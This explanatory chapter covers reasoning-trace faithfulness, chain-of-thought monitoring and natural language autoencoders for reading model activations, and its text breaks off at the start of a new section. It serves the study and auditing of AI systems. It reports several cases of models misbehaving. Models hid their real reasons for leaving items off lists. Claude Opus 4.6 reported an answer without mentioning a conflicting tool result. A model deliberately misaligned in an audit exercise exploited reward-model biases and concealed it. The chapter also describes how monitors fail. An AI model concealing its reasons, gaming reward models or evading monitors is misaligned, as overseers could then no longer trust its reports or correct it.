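In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 requests had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers then placed a sentence at the start of the model's trace, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were extreme ("I hate human") and others plausible, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Finally,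 the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Explanation gives the extreme reason | Explanation gives the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without the inserted sentence, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time, so text in the trace almost certainly changed the answer. Other text that a model writes for itself may not have as strong an effect, because "I must avoid Einstein" is an instruction about the answer, while a typical step in a trace, such as a count of days, affects the answer less directly.

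The inserted reason was visible in the trace, but when asked afterwards, the models mostly gave other reasons, such as wanting a diversity of fields. Some of the reported rates at which models cited the inserted reason may be too low. Hao and colleagues describe asking the question only when the item was missing, but they count a follow-up for all 30,000 responses. DeepSeek-R1 still listed the item in 43.6% of the responses with a plausible reason, so its rate among real omissions could be as high as about 63%. For extreme reasons, the same correction would raise its rate only from 5% to about 7%.

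Hao and colleagues call this concealment. They found that activation directions associated with sycophancy and deception were strongly active while the models explained themselves. This activity doesn't prove that those directions caused the explanations. The models may have produced the usual reasons for leaving somebody off a list, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave ordinary reasons for choosing stockings. Either way, an engineer learns more from reading the refund agent's trace than from asking the agent why it refused.

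### Which source the answer follows

Models can follow inserted text even when the evidence they were given contradicts it. Li, Shi and Li replaced the correct answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, but left all the evidence available to the model. Across four sizes of Qwen3, between 40% and 64% of previously correct answers became wrong.

They also created conflicts between a trace and newer evidence. In one, a model wrote its trace from a passage that gave the comedian Jimmy Fallon a false birthplace, and they then replaced that passage with the original. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the current passage in only 24% of such conflicts when it continued from a trace in its own thinking, but in 78% when a new request supplied the same trace first and the passage last. In two of the three models tested this way, most of the difference came from the order of the two texts.

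When the trace and the evidence agreed, removing the trace lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 4.7 points in both arrangements. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that the trace mattered equally in both, and would miss that in one the model usually repeated an outdated conclusion.

### Right answers with faulty steps

A trace can influence the answer and still be wrong as an argument. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models from scratch on artificial school mathematics, where a program can check whether every step uses the right quantities and gets the arithmetic right. All the training traces were valid, and none had more than 15 operations. The researchers then tested the model on longer problems:

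| Operations in the problem | Answers correct | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, about half of these invalid traces contained no formatting or arithmetic mistake. The fault, nearly always a step that used the wrong quantity, could be found only by comparing the trace with the original problem. The answer can still be correct by luck after such a step. In one example, two different quantities both equal 21, so using the wrong one does not change the answer.

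A trace like that might even be faithful, because the model may really have used the wrong quantity. Puduppully and colleagues say that their experiments don't measure faithfulness. The experiments show that a right answer is poor evidence that the steps before it are sound, and even poorer evidence on problems harder than those in training.

They also trained models on damaged traces. For one model, a block of scrambled tokens replaced the first 30% of the sentences. It still solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without a trace, so the traces helped even though nobody could have followed their beginning. Traces copied from unrelated problems did not help. Across all problems of up to 15 operations, the model trained on them got 82% right, and the model without a trace got 88%. These are tiny models on artificial problems, and Puduppully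 and colleagues warn against applying the numbers to leading systems.

### Errors that exist before the words

Some errors are detectable in activations before they reach the trace. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave a small Gemma model three-digit sums and recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the result. Their probes could recover the first digit the model was about to write. They could also recover the correct first digit, often even when the model was about to write a different one. Error detectors built on these signals predicted whether the model's digit would be right with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

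Detectors trained on plain sums were still over 80% accurate inside step-by-step solutions to word problems. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps and made none of the right ones wrong.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had found mistakes even earlier in the process, using the kind of artificial problem that Puduppully and colleagues later adopted. Before the model wrote its first step, probes could estimate which quantities it treated as necessary. When the model later calculated an unnecessary quantity, the probes had usually indicated that it treated that quantity as necessary from the start. The trace showed the unnecessary step but not the earlier error behind it.

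Ye and colleagues also took the model's short solutions as a sign that it planned ahead. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by asking about a different quantity in the same problem. Among correct answers to problems with 20 operations, the share containing unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and nearly all the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question. Part of the apparent planning was probably habit, because the training problems always asked about the last quantity in the chain.

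Probes would help the shop less than these results suggest, because one trained on arithmetic errors would find nothing wrong with the kettle refusal.

### Predicting behaviour from an incomplete trace

A reasoning trace can be useful to an overseer even if it omits many of the causes of an agent's behavior, because the overseer often needs to know only whether the agent is about to do something it shouldn't. For example, if the agent writes that it will delete a customer's complaint to improve its own record, the overseer can stop it without knowing what led it to that plan.

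The reply is strongest for the hard tasks on which, as Korbak and colleagues argue, a model needs its trace. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues distinguish reasoning that merely rationalizes an answer from reasoning that computes it. According to Li and colleagues, the paper argues that monitorability, not faithfulness, matters for overseeing a running system.

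On this view, hint tests examine traces when they are least informative, because copying an expert's answer takes no reasoning and so the answer depends little on the trace. Du and colleagues confirmed this with 100 moral dilemmas and a small Qwen3 model. At least one step clearly changed the chance of the final answer in 58% of the model's traces without a hint, but in only 15% with one. Similarly, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that monitorability on the MonitorBench benchmark was lower when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the reasoning along the way.

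This makes the reply a convincing explanation of why hint tests look so bad, but it doesn't guarantee that the text a model needs will be useful to a reader. The models trained on scrambled traces needed their text and still wrote parts of it that nobody could follow. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes the guarantee in its title. A model may have to write out a long plan to deceive an overseer, but many ordinary bugs involve steps as easy as the refund agent's subtraction, which it may not need to write out.

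Successful monitoring doesn't show that the trace helped, either. In a second study in their paper, Li and colleagues added hints from an authority to factual questions. A monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that hadn't, even though seven different analyses of the activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

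### How monitorable current models are

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more specific finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. According to a passage of the card reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the trace now contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. Davies and Bearman add that OpenAI says Astra can do far more tasks without any written reasoning, which weakens the argument from necessity.

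In its safety overview, OpenAI says that the evidence that such models could evade its monitors comes largely from tests that instruct them to do so. It has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and suggests that the risk "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". That would be more reassuring for detecting elaborate plots than for finding a bug in a simple task, such as a refund decision.

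The other leading developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models but says that its reasoning remains legible and informative. Anthropic still finds some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, though less in its more powerful models. Davies and Bearman proposed five indicators: outside access to traces, legibility, faithfulness, the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss, and how much traces improve monitoring over watching actions alone. By mid-October 2026, none of the three companies had reported all five. The companies also use different tasks and scoring methods, so nobody can rank their models from the published results.

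Academic studies show that the success of an audit depends heavily on the monitor. Across the three reasoning models in Li and colleagues' security study, the automatic judges labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, even though they had the reference answers. Two human reviewers of one model's analyses had an agreement score of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges' score with either reviewer was about 0.15. The analyses evidently contained much of the information a capable reader needed, but the judges failed to use it.

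### Editing and rerunning

A wrong step in a trace is worth testing for its effect on the final answer, particularly when that answer is also wrong. Du and colleagues trained models to pick out the steps that most affected the final answer, then checked the top 0.5% of steps on problems like those in training. When the answer was wrong, 55% to 60% of these steps mattered. When it was right, only 8% to 16% did, compared with about 2% for steps picked at random. The result for wrong answers may overstate how well the method works, because those answers often depend on the line that announces the answer, which is easy to spot.

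There may also be no single step that caused the wrong answer. When a small Qwen3 model wrote long traces, it moved towards its wrong answer gradually in 59% of cases and in one sudden step in 24%.

In the shop, the engineer could change the line about 36 days to "25 days since delivery", delete everything after it and let the agent continue from there, perhaps 50 times. She could then do the same with the original line. If refusals are much rarer after the edit, the decision depends on the count. If they aren't, the agent is probably refusing for some other reason.

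Deleting the later text matters because conclusions already in a trace are hard to correct. Li, Shi and Li studied failures in which a model had written its trace from irrelevant paragraphs. Adding the right evidence and having the model continue from the old trace repaired at most 22.9% of these failures, while having it write a new trace from the right evidence repaired 42.6% to 61.0%. In their tests of conflicting evidence, telling the model to verify its trace was also much less effective than having it reason again.

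A successful edit shows that the line can control this decision, but not why the agent wrote it. To find out why, the engineer has to change the inputs, for example by moving the order date in the file or adding a sentence to the instructions that specifies when the 30 days begin. She should then rerun the agent on other customers' orders.

A trace with no visible errors can still omit something that influenced the answer. Suppose another trace counts the days correctly and refuses the refund because the customer's photographs don't show the damage. That reason sounds fair, but the old complaint may still be influencing the decision. The engineer can remove the complaint from the file and rerun the case several times. If refusals become rarer, the trace left out a cause. If the refusal rate stays the same, she has ruled out the complaint but not the causes she hasn't tested.

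## How a model's internal activations are translated into English

A reasoning trace can leave out a cause, such as the old complaint in the customer's file. If the complaint influenced the refund agent, it probably affected the agent's activations, and software that translated those numbers into sentences might let the clerk read about it. Such software also allows the most direct comparison between numbers and sentences, because both should describe the same internal state.

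### Earlier ways to read an activation

The simplest method reuses the last step of the model's computation, in which a matrix converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied that matrix to activations from earlier layers and, in the post *interpreting GPT*, named the method the logit lens. For one version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it converted the 1,600 numbers of an activation into scores for 50,257 tokens. After the words "We train GPT-3, an", the top guesses in earlier layers included "enormous" and "massive". Such words are easy to read but don't explain much, and nostalgebraist cautioned that the lens shows only some of what activations contain. In the refund case, it might show that the agent was about to write "unfortunately", but not why.

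A sparse autoencoder has a larger vocabulary. It is a network that rebuilds an activation h from a learned dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, called features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where nearly all the weights f are zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application of the idea to language models. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out, training rewards accurate rebuilding and never checks whether a feature makes sense to a person. Someone has to look afterwards at the texts in which a feature is most active and write a label for it, such as "chocolate in recipes". There can be millions of features, so the software in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* has language models write the labels. A label may describe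 something that only tends to accompany what the feature responds to, in which case it can fail on new kinds of text. And if the dictionary has no feature for a concept, no label can mention it.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer questions about activations. A researcher inserts one or more activations into the oracle's prompt and adds a question in English, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classifications and the words just before or after an activation. One test used models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability technique.

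Oracles often give wrong answers and don't indicate when they are uncertain. They can also recover the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes as text inversion. An auditor who already has the text learns nothing new from such an answer. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues used models that had learned facts about imaginary people during training. The input contained only a person's name, and the oracle had to give a fact such as the person's favourite food. The oracles extracted some information that wasn't in the text, but not reliably. Those for open models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

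Like a probe, an oracle also helps only if someone already suspects what to look for.

### A round trip through English

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that needs neither a fixed dictionary nor a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from the problem that nobody has a correct description of an activation to use as a model answer. They judge a description by whether another model can recover the activation from it. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like this:

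1. The target model, which stays unchanged throughout, reads some text. Software records its activation h at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. A modified copy of the target, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. In place of one token in the prompt, it receives h itself, rescaled. It then writes an explanation z, made up of four or five short passages.
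3. Another copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z inside a fixed prompt. A learned adjustment (multiplying by a matrix and adding a vector) turns its activation at the last token into a guess at h.

The reconstructor never sees the original text or the activation, so whatever it learns about this particular h has to come through the explanation.

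Writing AR(z) for the reconstructor's guess, the loss is the average squared distance between guess and original:

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²].

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with that of a lazy system that always guesses the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²].

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. All the vectors have length 1 because the researchers rescale activations to that length. The average of the two activations is (0.6, 0).

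| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The loss is (0.08 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.24, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.64 = 0.625. This score doesn't show that one reconstruction is much better than the other. It also doesn't mean that 62.5% of the statements in the two explanations are true, since the calculation only compares vectors. Šekrst and Geld base their criticism on this point. They argue that a good reconstruction shows that the text is enough to identify the activation, but the text could do that while describing the activation wrongly.

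### Teaching the verbalizer to write

An unmodified copy of the target model writes nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features that matter most for predicting what comes next. One text, about the arrest of Korean officials in 1519, broke off in the middle of the phrase "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's summary mentioned the formal historical style, the coming account of a cabinet meeting and the need to finish the dynasty's name. The verbalizer then learns to produce such a summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the FVE is usually 0.3 to 0.4.

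Claude never sees the activations when it writes these summaries. It is told to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that its guesses introduce unknown biases. Claude tends to write short paragraphs with bold headings, and this format persists through the rest of training. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an independent commentary, argues that part of every explanation reflects Opus 4.5's notion of how a model's thoughts should sound. This worry is reasonable because an auditor could mistake the tone of an inner monologue for evidence that the model has one.

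The next stage trains both models without summaries. In each round, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. Training then adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error and makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the explanations that led to smaller errors. The verbalizer has to learn by reinforcement, using a score on the finished text, because ordinary training would require tracing the error back through the choice of words, which isn't possible. The reward is the negative logarithm of the squared error, so errors of 0.08 and 0.40 would give rewards of about 2.5 and 0.9. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a version of this method for the small model Qwen3-8B used 500 rounds, with eight explanations per activation.

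Nothing in this reward requires English. The verbalizer could invent a code that only the reconstructor understands, and in some early runs without a warm start, the text did become garbled while the FVE rose. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward:

β · D_KL(AV ‖ AV₀).

Here AV is the current verbalizer and AV₀ is the verbalizer as it was after the warm start. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far AV's next-token probabilities have moved from those of AV₀, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps the explanations fluent, but a false sentence in fluent English can also have a low penalty. A later experiment, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, found that a verbalizer trained from implausible summaries reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy.

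After training, the NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The explanations also became more useful for five prediction tasks with known answers, though some gains were small. For example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 on a classification task rose from 83% to 86%. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results are evidence that training improved the explanations, but not that the explanations are needed.

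### Do the words carry the information?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the explanations contained a hidden code by rewording them, as researchers do with reasoning traces. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but those changes also removed content. The FVE therefore seems to depend mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

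They also tried editing an explanation to change what the model did. An activation explanation normally has no effect on the model it describes, so they had to send the edit back as numbers. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the explanations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

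Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original).

They then pushed the model's activation at the line break in that direction, with a strength α:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

A strong enough push stopped the model from ending the line on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. It worked cleanly only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

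The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the push might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. When the user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and pushed the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often, though the edit contained no odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the push may have acted like an extra instruction in the prompt. The experiment shows that the edited content can affect the choice, but not that the model held the original belief. The behaviour is also fragile, since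 small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus 4.6 gave even numbers, and it appeared not to recur on Anthropic's public service.

### English questions, Russian answers

The two debugging cases come from Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and both appear in the model's system card. In the first, early versions of the model occasionally answered an English message in another language. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes an example in which the model replied in Russian to a distressed person writing at 3 am with a glass of vodka beside them and their mother asleep in the next room.

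The word "vodka" wasn't needed to make the model reply in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the tokens of the conversation and found that the explanations referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. It seemed to be treating the user as a Russian speaker on very slight evidence.

They then counted the languages mentioned in the explanations for five conversations with unwanted replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each conversation, the explanations persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model wrote anything in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This suggests that the verbalizer was not just mentioning languages at random and sometimes being right by luck.

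The pattern suggested that somebody might have translated foreign-language prompts into English for training and forgotten to translate the answers. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect faint signs of the user's "real" language and reply in it. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs.

This is a good case for readable explanations because the readers needed an idea more than a measurement. The explanations showed that the model was representing the user's native language. They didn't mention faulty training data, but people who knew how Anthropic prepares its data worked out that it was the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought of the right question to ask an activation oracle. They add that a question like "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests its own answer, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian has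 had no such cue, because it isn't asked a question. The faulty data are strong independent support for the diagnosis, and an engineer could settle whether it is right by retraining the model without them.

### The tool result that disappeared

In the other case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and told it to use a tool that runs code. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions described the tool's output as hidden from the user and required the model to report results accurately. It reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

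The user now wrongly thinks the tool produced the number. A check of final answers would not have caught this, because the number is correct. Automated tests of the model's behaviour had already found cases in which it ignored surprising tool results, and the researchers wanted to know why.

The NLA explanations suggested that the model worked out 491 before calling the tool and went back to that stored answer when it replied. They also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the mismatch as it answered and hadn't planned to deceive.

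To check this, they made an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to a particular output. In the graph, features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool ran. When the model wrote its answer, the stored result contributed more than the tool's result did. This supports the account that the answer was precomputed, but it is little evidence about whether the model was being deceptive. The absence of deceptive language at earlier tokens is also only weak evidence against deception, because the NLA reads one layer and can miss things.

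Šekrst and Geld describe an earlier experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph indicated that a "Texas" feature led to the answer, Austin. To test this, the researchers suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. The equivalent test here would be to suppress "ends with 91" and see whether the model reports 492.

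The tool case also required evidence beyond the English output. The researchers used the NLA to decide what to look for, but they confirmed it with the kind of specialized diagram that the English was meant to save people from reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this order, with a quick reading to form hypotheses and then slower methods to check them.

### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

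Case studies can't show how often a method succeeds, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its hidden motive was to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Those earlier researchers first trained it on invented documents describing an Oxford study that supposedly found 52 biases common to all reward models, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

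The auditor had to find the cause behind the odd behaviour and list as many of the behaviours as it could. It was another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the earlier work on this target. Depending on the condition, it could use some or all of the following:

- conversations with the target
- an NLA
- a sparse autoencoder
- a search of the target's training data

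To win, a report had to establish that the target had learned about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just spot the chocolate. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had tuned until it matched their own grades on 22 reports. They had also added a clause crediting evidence from inside the model, because the older rubric gave such evidence too little credit. The clause seems fair, but it favours tools that read activations.

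Anthropic gives the winning rates without training data as 12% to 15% with the NLA and under 3% without it. The wider results look like this:

| Training data the auditor could search | Adding the NLA | Adding the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| First stage only, including the invented documents | No gain | No reliable gain |
| All stages | More wins | No reliable gain |

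In a typical successful audit without training data, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the answer and found explanations that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases. The explanations helped the auditor connect a behaviour to its cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours it found.

When the auditor could search the first-stage documents, it often typed "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. With that access, reading activations was a distraction. The auditor did worse when it had access to all the training data, because it assumed the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there.

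### Why the sparse autoencoder didn't help

The sparse autoencoder found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of a reward-model bias. It was trained on generic text, which probably contained too little about such biases to form a clear feature. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes earlier work in which interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning the same game. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, those agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own data, including the invented documents, and failed with one trained without those documents.

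The NLA's training text didn't contain the documents either, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned target, so the verbalizer's weights already contained the invented study. It could have detected chocolate in an activation and filled in the rest from those weights. When the researchers trained NLAs on a later layer, though, the explanations still mentioned individual biases but not reward models. If the verbalizer were relying only on information stored in its weights, the choice of layer shouldn't matter so much.

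Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier research on this target had found a reward-model feature there. An NLA at the usual depth might have missed the motive, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have earlier research to guide the choice of layer. Even at the right layer, the auditor failed more than five times in six.

The experiment supports one premise of the case for plain language, which is that an open vocabulary can express a concept missing from the dictionary. It gives less support to the idea that sentences are easier to use than other formats, because feature labels are also in English and the two sources differed in what they could mention. The auditor was a language model, so the experiment does not show whether a person would have won more often with the NLA or would have missed the one useful phrase in pages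 of text.

### False details in a true theme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLA explanations contain many false statements, which they call confabulations. For example, an explanation of the carrot couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt. To look for patterns in these errors, they ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 identify each claim about the text and judge whether it was true.

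The explanations were right more often about a text's theme than about names, quotations and other details. One correctly said that its text was about Korean historical records, but also cited a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were related to the text in this way, which makes them harder to spot than unrelated ones.

The researchers also compared the explanation at the last token of each text with explanations at the tokens just before it, and found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Repetition is reasonable evidence, but neighbouring activations resemble each other and the same verbalizer writes all the explanations, so ten repetitions are much weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations.

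The reconstructor gives a weaker signal of whether a claim is true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge single claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though they contributed so little to the reconstruction. Later versions of the NLA gave readers more information, but the quality of the writing steadily declined because nothing in the reward favours clear prose.

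All these findings concern claims that someone can check against the text, but an auditor is usually more interested in claims about the model. For example, an explanation of the kettle refusal might read "customer with repeated complaints, 45 days since purchase, suspicion of abuse". The clerk can see from the file that the 45 is wrong, but she can't tell from it whether the agent represented the customer as a likely cheat. She could treat the suspicion as a lead and test it as she would a doubtful reasoning trace.

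Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention other weaknesses that careful reading won't fix. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so its output can include inferences that go beyond the activation, and nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which phrase. A model might also contain information that it can't express in words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. Probes and sparse autoencoders use simpler calculations, which leave less room for fabrication.

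### Choosing what to read

The computing power needed for training also limits the method. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the reinforcement stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. A team that adapts an existing model may not have to repeat this training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA loses little FVE when applied to a lightly retrained version of its model, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that unchanged verbalizers could still name a retrained model's secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

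An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 2,000-token refund case would produce about a million tokens, far more than a clerk could read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider explaining every token impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and production audits often involve longer ones.

Auditors have to pick a few token positions to read, and they can miss the relevant ones. In one safety test, researchers read explanations at 50 random tokens of each response to see whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They found fewer signs of suspicion than in the model's own writing, apparently because the model expressed the suspicion in a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. Even the explanations for tokens right beside that passage didn't mention the suspicion.

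## What activation explanations reveal and what they miss

If an explanation of the kettle refusal mentions "repeated complaints" and "suspicion of abuse", an auditor still has to check whether the agent represented the customer as a likely cheat. A high reconstruction score (FVE) doesn't prove that it did, because a false explanation can also help the reconstructor.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

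Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying an activation, which means giving enough detail to tell it apart from others, and characterizing it, which means stating what it does in the computation. In their example, an explanation links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words identify the activation, but an auditor cares mostly about the claim about bad news, which characterizes it.

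The reconstructor may need only the words, in which case deleting the claim about bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector. An engineer could test the claim better by suppressing the activation and checking whether the model then delivers bad news more bluntly.

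Šekrst and Geld accept the objection that characterizing words affect the reconstruction, as the change from "reward" to "penalty" did for Claude Opus 4.6. But they point out that the researchers learned what the new vector did by steering the model with it and observing its answers. They couldn't have learned this from the reconstruction score.

False claims can even raise an explanation's score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a false claim on a related subject hurt the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. This makes sense, since naming the wrong Korean chronicle still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score depends on closeness to the right subject, and that true claims score higher only because they are usually the closest.

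### Swapping two words

In October 2026, Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that people will understand an explanation correctly. For example, someone could change a working NLA's verbalizer to write "delivery" wherever it would have written "order", and the reverse, then change the reconstructor to swap the words back before it does anything else. The reconstruction score would stay the same, but people would misunderstand explanations that contain either word.

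In this invented example, one activation represents counting the 30 days from the order date and the other represents counting them from delivery:

| Activation | Original word | Word after the swap | Reconstruction, before and after | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): counting from the order date | "order" | "delivery" | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 |
| (0, 1): counting from delivery | "delivery" | "order" | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.08 |

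The average activation is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.5 from each activation. The FVE is therefore 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84 both before and after the swap. But a clerk who reads the swapped explanation of the kettle case will believe the agent counted from delivery and look for the fault somewhere else.

The general proof is just as short. Let σ be any rule that replaces each text with a different one and never gives two texts the same replacement, and let σ⁻¹ undo it. If AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor and ∘ means "applied after", the altered pair computes

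(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ (σ⁻¹ ∘ σ) ∘ AV = AR ∘ AV.

What a person learns from an NLA's text depends on whether the NLA uses words as that person does. A score based only on the input activations and their reconstructions doesn't measure this, because it stays the same as long as both are unchanged, even if the NLA uses words differently.

The proof doesn't show that training produces swapped words. The penalty for drifting from the warm-start style makes a wholesale swap unlikely, and Denamganaï grants that good scores and understandable text may go together in practice. But the verbalizer that started from implausible summaries nearly matched the standard one on reconstruction, even though a judging model found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard one's.

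Denamganaï also checked two released NLAs for private codes by giving each one's explanations to the other's reconstructor. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor recovered as much from the explanations as the reconstructor trained with them. For another open model, Gemma-3-12B, the NLA's own reconstructor did better in one version of the test, so its explanations may rely partly on a private code.

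### The right conversation but the wrong details

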